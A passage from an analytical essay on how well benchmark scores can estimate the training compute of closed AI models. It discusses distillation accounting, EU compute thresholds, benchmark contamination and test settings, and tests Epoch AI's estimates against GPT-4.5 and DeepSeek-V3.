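Most of this argument concerns what OpenAI had reason to do, and Epoch AI says the exact numbers are uncertain. Its database figure for GPT-4.5 is also imputed from benchmark scores. Chip supply gives some independent support. According to Transformer, continuing the hundredfold growth between GPT generations would have required about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit around half its chips for three months, while also needing them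 to serve users and run experiments. This is good evidence against the benchmark estimates above 10^27 FLOP, but it does not show that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

A large reinforcement learning stage would narrow the compute gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. If GPT-5's post-training used as much compute as its pretraining, its total would be twice the pretraining figure. That would still be less than GPT-4.5's total as long as GPT-5's pretraining used less than half as much compute as GPT-4.5 did. In Epoch AI's illustration, it used only a tenth as much.

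OpenAI's loss record of November 2026 includes GPT-4.5 and later base models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. It plots loss against date, so it can't be used to confirm Epoch AI's ranking of the two models or to test the forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Raschka would still like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The comparison does cast doubt on a different entry in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.1 as above 10^25 FLOP partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, so could GPT-4.1, which leaves only Epoch AI's other reason for the entry, that OpenAI had more hardware by then.

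### What a student gains from its teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts the next token and then learns which token came next. In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than a single correct answer because they also show which other tokens were plausible. Alternatively, the teacher can write text for the student to train on. In both cases, the student benefits from patterns the teacher learned through its own training run.

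In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues measured when distillation saves compute. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some experiments, they trained six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters and distilled each into students of different sizes at four fixed levels of student compute. In others, they kept the students the same and varied the teachers' size and training data. Students and teachers trained on different parts of the text, and the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then fitted an equation that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%.

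The teacher's effect on the student depended only on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text was as useful as a large teacher trained on less if both predicted text equally well. Using a better teacher improved the student only up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate the teacher well and the student's loss rose.

If the teacher's compute is not counted, distillation beats ordinary training up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that level, ordinary training does at least as well. Distillation therefore inflates a compute estimate most when the student has had relatively little training for its size.

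Distillation loses this advantage if the teacher's training compute is counted too. For a given total compute and student size, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model trained in the ordinary way. The teacher and student together must therefore use more compute than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. So a curve fitted to ordinary models with the same recipe will underestimate the combined total, even if it overestimates the student's share. This applies when the teacher has only one student, since a developer that distils several students from one teacher can divide the teacher's training compute among them.

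### Four ways to count

Busbridge and colleagues divide the total into three parts. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter per token, their formula becomes

total compute ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number of tokens used to train the teacher. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work in producing predictions for the student, and the third is the teacher's own training.

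Suppose a teacher model with 70 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a student model with 8 billion parameters learns from it over 2 trillion tokens. Suppose the student's benchmark scores give an imputed compute of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. These numbers are invented but realistic in size.

| What counts | Compute (FLOP) | Error of the imputed figure |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 9.6 × 10^22 | 5 times too high |
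| Student's training and teacher's predictions | 3.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 times too high |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 6.4 × 10^24 | 13 times too low |
| All three | 6.7 × 10^24 | 13 times too low |

The student and its scores are the same in every row. Only the definition differs, but that changes the true figure by a factor of 70 and determines whether the estimate is too high or too low.

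Epoch AI's database counts the compute of any pretrained component, but its definition doesn't mention teacher models, which pass on outputs instead of parameters. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI leaves open whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its data. If GPT-5 had trained on data from GPT-4.5, for example, including the teacher's compute would automatically make GPT-5's total higher than GPT-4.5's.

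Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer deciding whether a model exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk must count the compute used to generate any synthetic training data that is not public. This includes data the developer later discards, so if it generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The developer need not count the training of a parent model used in distillation, or the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access.

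These rules are closest to the second row of the table. The guidelines mention synthetic data but not a teacher's probabilities for existing text, though under them developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, as in the first row.

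The choice of which compute to count can decide whether a model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For students with more than about 10 billion parameters and budgets above roughly 10^25 FLOP, Busbridge and colleagues calculate that the best plan divides compute equally between training the teacher, generating its predictions and training the student. With a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the student's training takes 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. Adding the teacher's predictions brings the count to 1.6 × 10^25, above it. The equal division is an extrapolation far beyond the scale of their experiments, but even a rather different split could leave the two counts on opposite sides of the threshold.

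### Distilled reference models

Some reference models are also distilled, which causes an error in the opposite direction. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM among the families whose developers have used distillation in pretraining. If the database records only the compute used to train the student models, these models look unusually efficient and raise the fitted curve. The compute estimate for a closed model trained without a teacher would then be too low.

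DeepSeek-V3 shows how hard it can be to find models free of these effects. Amodei describes it as a purely pretrained model with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek partly distilled it from a version of its reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek had built on DeepSeek-V2.5. DeepSeek-V3 therefore inherited some of the benefit of reasoning training, although it is not usually classed as a reasoning model. An analyst who used it as a non-reasoning reference would include part of that benefit in the curve.

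A public statement removes most of the doubt about whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, had a teacher. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied rumours about the model and wrote that its training had not involved "a larger or more expensive model" in any way. He had an interest in the subject, since he was arguing that DeepSeek's cost advantage over American companies was smaller than people thought. But he was in a position to know, and the claim is specific enough to be embarrassing if false.

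The statement leaves open whether a model of equal or lower cost generated some of the training data, but one such teacher could at most double the total, not counting the compute used to generate the data. In the invented example, counting the teacher's training multiplied the total by 67. Epoch AI's imputed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet may still be wrong because Anthropic's methods were better or worse than those used for the reference models, but it is unlikely to be wrong because of a hidden, much larger teacher.

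## How much do contamination and test conditions shift the result?

Two models with the same training compute and equally good methods can still get different scores on the same benchmark. One model's training data may have included the benchmark's questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. Its developer may have trained it on similar questions from outside the benchmark. Or the testers may have run the two models with different prompts, settings or tools.

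These effects distort a compute estimate only when they differ between the closed model and its references. Suppose contamination adds c percentage points to the closed model's score and r points to every reference model's score. If scores rise by β points per tenfold increase in compute, the estimate is off by

(c − r) / β orders of magnitude

Epoch AI's slope for GPQA Diamond is 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute. At that slope, if contamination adds six points to a closed model's score but none to the reference models' scores, the compute estimate is too high by a factor of 3.2. If only the reference models gain the six points, the estimate is too low by the same factor, and if all the models gain them, the errors cancel. Special preparation for a test and generous test settings affect the estimate in the same way.

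The size of the error in the compute estimate depends on which curve is used. The 12-point slope comes from a trend across many developers' models, including weak ones that score near the floor. The curve through Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-405B rises about 25 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest, which would reduce the error from a factor of 3.2 to 1.7. Other benchmarks have different slopes, so applying the GPQA figure to them gives only a rough conversion.

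### Leaked test questions

Many benchmarks are on the public web with their answers, and developers collect training text from there. If a fraction L of the questions has leaked and a model gets all of those right, its score rises from s to s + L(1 − s). Weak models therefore gain the most, as long as they can memorise the answers.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics.

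The researchers also asked how much extra training compute would lower the loss as much as the leak did. They fitted a curve of loss on the test solutions against training compute, and for clean models it levelled off at 3.59. No amount of compute would bring a clean model below that level, but almost every model trained on even one copy got below it. Estimating such a model's compute from the clean curve would therefore give an infinite result. However, this finding concerns loss, and one copy barely changed the scores.

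The doses of test data were also very high. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of the training text for the largest model, which had 344 million parameters. The same 100 copies would make up about 0.001% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3-70B. Larger models memorise more easily, but further training on fresh text weakens the effect of the leaked text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models partly forget leaked answers as training continues, although answers repeated 144 times still had a measurable effect much later.

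*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checks released models for overfitting to GSM8K using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 unpublished problems. People wrote these to match the originals in number of steps and size of answers. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. They also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes. A model that does much worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K has therefore probably overfitted to GSM8K.

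The largest drops on the new test were about eight points, equivalent to a factor of 4.6 in compute at the GPQA slope. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that strong models can solve the problems whether or not they have seen them. Careful data filtering by the leading developers could also explain the difference, but Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

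This pattern would bias compute estimates downwards, because small open models often serve as references. Epoch AI's Llama 3 filter could worsen the bias, because contamination can lift a model's score above the cut-off.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) measured differences in contamination directly by comparing the scores of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. They subtracted the gap for a clean model, since some paraphrases were harder than the originals. The median remaining gap was zero, and the 95th percentile was 3.5 points, or a factor of two in compute at the GPQA slope. The largest was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, which would be a factor of 23 at the same slope. Contamination therefore hardly affects the compute estimate for a typical model in this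 group, but can make it very wrong for an occasional one.

Paraphrased questions don't catch every leak, because a model that has learned an answer, and not just a string of text, can still use it when the wording changes. Xiao and Cheng's method missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, though newly written questions exposed those models. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) invented tasks whose answers depended on arbitrary facts that no model could work out. He taught half of the facts to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy, so for each task one copy knew the fact and the other didn't. Knowing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and by almost as much when he reworded the task.

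Recent models may be more contaminated than the 47 that Xiao and Cheng studied. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks by letting each keep writing after it had answered a question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 35% of GPQA's main set, which includes GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA.

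If a model that would otherwise score 50% on GPQA had memorized the answers to 35% of the questions, it would score about 67%. That would multiply its compute estimate by about 28 if scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, or by five on the Llama 3 curve.

The researchers also recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell by 16.6 points, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5. This overcorrects, since a model could have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the method counted only near-exact copies as leaks, so it may have missed others.

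There are also signs of leaks in post-training. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden grading rules from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, in 14% of tasks, compared with 2% for Kimi K3. An analyst who used K3.1 Pro as a reference would risk underestimating the compute of an uncontaminated closed model.

### Training aimed at the test

Developers can prepare a model for a test without cheating. They can include exam-style questions in pretraining, rewrite web pages as questions and answers, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The model then learns the format or subject of the test, and its score rises by more than its general ability.

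Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with known compute. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, which shrank the gap to a statistically insignificant half a point on each test.

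In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Llama 2-70B used ten times the compute of Llama 2-7B and scored 26 points higher on MMLU. At that rate, the 7-point advantage would nearly double the compute estimate for a newer model. On GSM8K, the 19-point advantage would triple the estimate even if scores rose by 40 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

A further experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage came from practice with the format rather than from leaked answers. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual method is to pick the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Tested this way, newer models were no better than older ones. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from lettered options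 to the continuation method almost eliminated their lead.

Practice also lowers the amount of compute at which MMLU scores begin to rise above chance. Among the older models, the rise started at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it started at 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, 23 times lower.

The effect was less clear on harder tests. The gap on GPQA was only 1.4 points and almost vanished after fine-tuning, but most of these models scored close to chance, where compute makes little difference. On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning reduced the gap only from 3.6 points to 2.4. This may be partly because the practice questions mostly had four options and MMLU-Pro has ten. On a four-option version of MMLU-Pro, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6.

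*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured how much compute this kind of preparation saves. The researchers ranked web documents by how closely they resembled practice questions from ten benchmarks, removed text that overlapped with the test questions, and trained more than 500 models on different selections. To match the scores of models trained on the best-matching documents, models trained on a strong general-purpose selection needed about 2.1 times as much compute, and models trained on unfiltered text needed about 4.7 times as much. A compute estimate that used either group as its reference models would be too high by the same factor. The experiments stopped at 10^22 FLOP, and larger models did best with less aggressive filtering, so the savings may differ for frontier models.

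Some of this advantage is already part of the yearly efficiency gains that researchers call algorithmic progress. An analyst who corrects a recent model's estimate for both its date and its test preparation may count the same advantage twice.

### Prompts, settings and tools

The same model can score differently under different test conditions. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times, and the model averaged 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch attributes the gap to different test settings, but can't say which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts or temperature (how random the model's output is).

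At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 10-point gap changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(10/12), or about 7. On the Llama 3 curve, a score of 55% gives 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP and a score of 65% gives 1.4 × 10^26, which is 2.5 times as much. Epoch AI's own figures also vary. Its table of scores and compute lists 58% for the same model.

Such a large gap may be unusual. Epoch AI compared its GPQA scores for a selection of top models with the developers' own and found no statistically significant differences. This is only weak reassurance for compute estimates, because with a standard error of three points, a gap isn't significant until it reaches about six points, which corresponds to a factor of 3.2 in compute.

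Scores on the same benchmark can come from different test conditions. *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, from The Decoder, reports that standard testing programs use different prompts and temperatures for GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on agent tasks, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and take repeated steps) has a huge effect on scores, especially for weaker models. The same article identifies faults at the companies that host models as the biggest source of errors. Testers often reach open models through outside hosts, so these faults may lower the scores of the open models used as references and make a closed model's compute look too high.

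Marking errors can also distort scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used testing program accepted only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions until it was corrected in August 2025. If it rejected models' correct answers at the same rate, a model that answered 50% of the questions correctly would have scored 35%. At Epoch AI's slope for MATH Level 5 of 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the estimate would be more than seven times too high if the reference models' scores contained this error and the closed model's score did not.

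Access to documents can also raise a model's score without more training. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models look up passages from pretraining datasets while answering. On MMLU, this helped about as much as using five times the pretraining compute. If a closed model can search for information and the reference models cannot, an analyst could therefore overestimate its compute by a similar factor.

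### Which remedies work through an API?

Outsiders usually reach a closed model through an API, which lets them send questions and receive answers but not inspect or change the model. This limits which effects of contamination and test conditions they can correct for.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or private test | Leaked questions | Practice with the format or subject | Yes |
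| One evaluator for all models | Most differences in prompts, marking and tools | Leaks and practice | Yes |
| Same fine-tuning for all models | Most differences in practice | Leaked questions | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning |

An analyst estimating compute can use a new test that doesn't match an old one, as long as the reference models and the closed model all take it, because the analyst can fit a new curve to the results. GSM1k needed to match GSM8K because its purpose was to measure overfitting. But a test stays private only if the companies that receive the questions don't train on them. Zhang and colleagues thought that developers probably would not train on GSM1k questions sent through their APIs, but held some problems back in case they did.

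Taking all scores from one evaluator is the easiest of these remedies, and it would have avoided the choice between 65% and 55% for Claude. Epoch AI already does this for several benchmarks, with published prompts and repeated runs. Some differences remain, because it uses each API's default temperature and gives no marks for answers in the wrong format. A compute estimate loses the benefit if it combines developers' own scores for closed models with independent scores for the reference models.

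Fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions strengthens the link between score and compute the most. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment with older models, it raised the share of variation in MMLU scores that compute explained from 63% to 95%. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the practice questions with reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no training data for the task. This method made model rankings more consistent on GSM8K and another mathematics test, but it still changes the model.

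An analyst who can't fine-tune the closed model could still fine-tune the open reference models on tasks like those in the benchmark. Newer models gained little from this extra training, which suggests that they had already had most of the task-specific training that would help them. If the same is true of the closed model, comparing it with the fine-tuned references would be roughly fair. If it has had less of this training, the compute estimate will be too low.

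## How close have the estimates come?

Efficient methods, post-training, leaked questions and test settings can each push a compute estimate up or down, and nobody can add up their effects for a closed model. An analyst can measure the total error only on models with known compute, by estimating it from their benchmark scores and comparing the estimate with the known figure.

Epoch AI checked its method with a leave-one-out test. It removed a reference model from the data, fitted the curves to the rest, and estimated the missing model's compute from its benchmark scores. It repeated the test with all three sizes of Llama 3 removed at once.

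| Held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
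| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch AI reports an average error factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The seven errors in the table also average 2.2, but all are below 5.0, so the reported figures may cover models that are not in the table.

The scores help, because guessing without them does worse. The six models span a 53-fold range of compute, with a geometric mean of 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who always guessed that mean would be off by a factor of 4.8 on average over the same seven rows, even though they would be using the true mean.

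DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error. The GPQA Diamond curve through two Llama models put its compute 14 times too high. Epoch AI's broader set of benchmarks and reference models did much better but was still far off. Without DeepSeek-V2, the average error in the table falls from 2.2 to 1.8. The errors also depend slightly on which compute values are treated as true. The test uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Llama 3-70B, which comes from counting operations. With the 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the error for that model shrinks from 3.2 to 2.5.

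### Why holding out a whole family is fairer

When Epoch AI removed only Llama 3.1-405B, the two smaller Llama 3 models stayed in the fit. Meta trained all three in similar ways, so the smaller ones provided information about how efficiently Meta uses compute. An analyst studying a closed model often has no similar models to use, because the developer has withheld their compute too. Removing all three Llama 3 models reproduces that situation and is a harder test, since the curves are fitted to three fewer points.

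The average error was similar for the family (2.1) and for the models held out one at a time (2.3). But a single estimate can be unstable. In the family test, taking the two smaller models out of the fit raised the estimate for Llama 3.1-405B from 2.6 × 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimated compute ratios between the three models were also far off. Llama 3-70B used about nine times as much compute as Llama 3-8B, but the estimated ratio was 57. The 405B model used six times as much as the 70B model, but the estimated ratio was 2.3.

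A test on one model family can't show how large the error would be for a typical developer. Epoch AI had also used the Llama 3 curve to decide which other reference models to keep. Unless it chose those models again for this test, the Llama models still influenced the fit even after Epoch removed them.

That filter makes the test easier than the real task. The models from other developers had passed an efficiency check before Epoch AI tested the method on them. The check requires knowing a model's compute, so nobody can apply it to a closed model. Because the test leaves out inefficient models, it can't reveal large underestimates like the one the GPQA Diamond curve gave for GPT-4.

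The sample is narrow in other ways. All six models came out between April and September 2024, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates would be for a closed model released a year after its references. The models come from three developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, all of which disclosed enough for others to calculate the compute. A developer that keeps its compute secret may also have private data or do more post-training. Only Llama 3.1-405B used more than 10^25 FLOP, the range in which Epoch AI placed the closed models it cared about most.

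### The figures for closed models

Epoch AI published a list, running to mid-2025, of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. For seven of them, it estimated training compute from benchmark scores alone. The developers do not appear to have disclosed the compute of any of the seven since then, so the estimates can only be checked indirectly.

| Model | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
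| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Said to be similar to GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.2 × 10^25 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Reported cost implies roughly 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 3.6 × 10^25 | None |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI's later range is 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Hardware implies roughly 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 |

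Epoch AI notes that Claude 3 Opus's training compute is "known to be similar" to GPT-4's. The figures for the two models differ by a factor of only 1.3, but the GPT-4 figure is itself an estimate with a fivefold interval.

The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the one Epoch AI derived from the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic described the two models' costs in almost the same words. The imputed figure is close to the middle of the range, but the range is so wide that this is at most mild support. Epoch AI's newer data, which cover models up to June 2026, list a slightly lower figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, marked as speculative.

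The range for GPT-4o comes from Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending, which gave 10th and 90th percentiles for the model's compute. The imputed figure is towards the top of this range, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.2 × 10^25. The range is barely an independent check, because Epoch AI cites no separate evidence for it and may have had its own imputed figure in mind.

The ranking of these models is also doubtful. The highest of the seven estimates is only four times the lowest, while the average error in the leave-one-out test was a factor of 2.2. The 5% difference between the estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too small to show which model used more compute.

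### GPT-4.5: two estimates 62 times apart

GPT-4.5 is the one model on the list with evidence strong enough to prove the method wrong, and it does. The published figures differ enormously:

| Basis | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Number of chips and length of training | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.7 × 10^26 |
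| Epoch AI, latest figure | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| MIT dataset | 4.0 × 10^27 |

The tenfold comparison comes from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company by then. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes him as writing that the model "saw 10X more pretraining compute than GPT4". The low end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and ten times that is still more than the figure estimated from GPT-4.5's scores.

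The hardware evidence concerns a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. From satellite images and an outside estimate, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the low end is

40,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.40 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

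and the high end is 5.7 × 10^26. The low end combines two cautious assumptions and is still almost twice the imputed figure.

The true number of chips may be higher. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and the team "had to go to multicluster training". At the OpenAI prices Lockwood lists, GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, which Lockwood thinks probably reflects its size. Price is a rough guide to size, but a gap that wide fits poorly with the imputed figures, in which GPT-4.5 used only 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o.

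Epoch AI has since replaced its benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what 100,000 H100s would perform in 110 days at 40% utilisation. It labels the new figure "Likely", meaning it should be accurate within a factor of ten. If the new figure is right, the benchmark estimate was too low by a factor of about six, which is above the 90% range from the leave-one-out test. The revision also fits Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI now estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, slightly more than its original estimate for GPT-4.5.

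The MIT figure for GPT-4.5, from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, is about ten times Epoch AI's new estimate and much too high. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take more than three years to perform that many operations. If GPT-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts model and the study counted all its parameters, as it did for DeepSeek-V3, that would explain part of the excess.

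Correcting the figure changes some of the study's results. In its comparison of Llama 2-70B with GPT-4.5, greater compute adds 2.9 to the logit of the MMLU-Pro score, and a drop in model-specific efficiency subtracts 1.3. With the corrected figure of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-4.5 used about 480 times as much compute as Llama 2-70B, not about 5,000 times. Using the same coefficients, greater compute then adds 2.1 and the drop in efficiency subtracts 0.5, so more than half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency came from the original compute figure.

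Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 was far too low. This is surprising because Epoch AI had declined to impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, expecting an overestimate, and the version it tested came out only about three weeks before GPT-4.5. A correction for algorithmic progress would have lowered the GPT-4.5 estimate further. GPT-4.5 evidently scored lower for its compute than the reference models did, which is a risk of excluding less efficient models from the reference set.

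### DeepSeek-V3: an error in the other direction

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, makes a good comparison because DeepSeek disclosed enough to calculate its compute, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's leave-one-out table does not include it, but the Epoch Capabilities Index allows a simple version of the test. In Epoch AI's newer data, Llama 3.1-8B scores 115.1 and Llama 3.1-405B scores 129.0, with 32 times the compute. That is 9.3 index points per tenfold increase. (Epoch AI refits the index regularly, and its earlier data gave 7.1.)

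An estimate then needs one reference model:

estimate = reference compute × 10^(score gap / 9.3)

DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.0 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. The table shows the formula's compute estimates for both, starting from each of three reference models released in the second half of 2024. Phi-4 is a small Microsoft model. The errors for GPT-4.5 are relative to an assumed true compute of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

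| Reference model | Its compute (FLOP) | Its index score | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 | Estimate for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 | 1.0 × 10^26 (31 times too high) | 3.2 × 10^26 (1.2 times too low) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.1 | 2.1 × 10^25 (6 times too high) | 6.5 × 10^25 (6 times too low) |
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 131.0 | 1.5 × 10^24 (2 times too low) | 4.8 × 10^24 (80 times too low) |

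With Llama 3.1-405B as the reference model, the estimate is very good for GPT-4.5 and very poor for DeepSeek-V3. With Phi-4, it is very good for DeepSeek-V3 and very poor for GPT-4.5. No reference model would give good estimates for both, because the 4.6-point gap between their scores always converts into a factor of about three in compute, and the actual factor is about 115.

Starting from Qwen2.5-72B gives almost the same compute estimate for GPT-4.5 as Epoch AI's original procedure. This supports the idea that efficient reference models lowered that estimate, though the match may be a coincidence.

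Part of DeepSeek-V3's advantage comes from its partial distillation from a reasoning model. Correcting for release dates would also reduce the error in its estimates. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress a year, the error would fall from a factor of 31 to about 12 with Llama as the reference, and from a factor of 6 to about 3.4 with Qwen. The same correction would make every estimate for GPT-4.5 worse.

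One OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, allows a similar check on the company's own methods. Epoch AI estimates that training this downloadable model, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. It labels the estimate "Confident", which means accurate to within a factor of three. The model scores 140.6 on the index, three points more than GPT-4.5, with about 1/78 of the compute. With Llama 3.1-405B as the reference, the formula gives 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 137 times Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's rules would have excluded gpt-oss-120b because it is a reasoning model, and an error this large shows why that rule is sensible.

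### Does Epoch AI still use the method?

Epoch AI's documentation still describes how to impute training compute from benchmark scores, and its AI model database page says that some speculative entries may be based on such scores. But Epoch AI seems to have stopped publishing these estimates for new closed models. Its data up to June 2026 give no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, or for four models whose compute it had imputed earlier: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

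Epoch AI may still stand by those older estimates despite the blanks. The same table lists index scores, so adding compute figures derived from benchmarks could lead to circular analysis. Epoch AI also kept imputed figures separate in an earlier comparison of training compute inside and outside China, based on data from January 2025. It imputed figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but left them out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its estimates. Including them in the comparison did not noticeably change the results.

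Epoch AI's rule against imputing compute for reasoning models is probably enough to explain why it has few such estimates for new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now build reasoning into their leading models, which leaves few important closed models to which Epoch AI would apply the method. Its compute figures for 2026 are mostly for downloadable models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24 FLOP).

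## How wide should the interval be, and what can it support?

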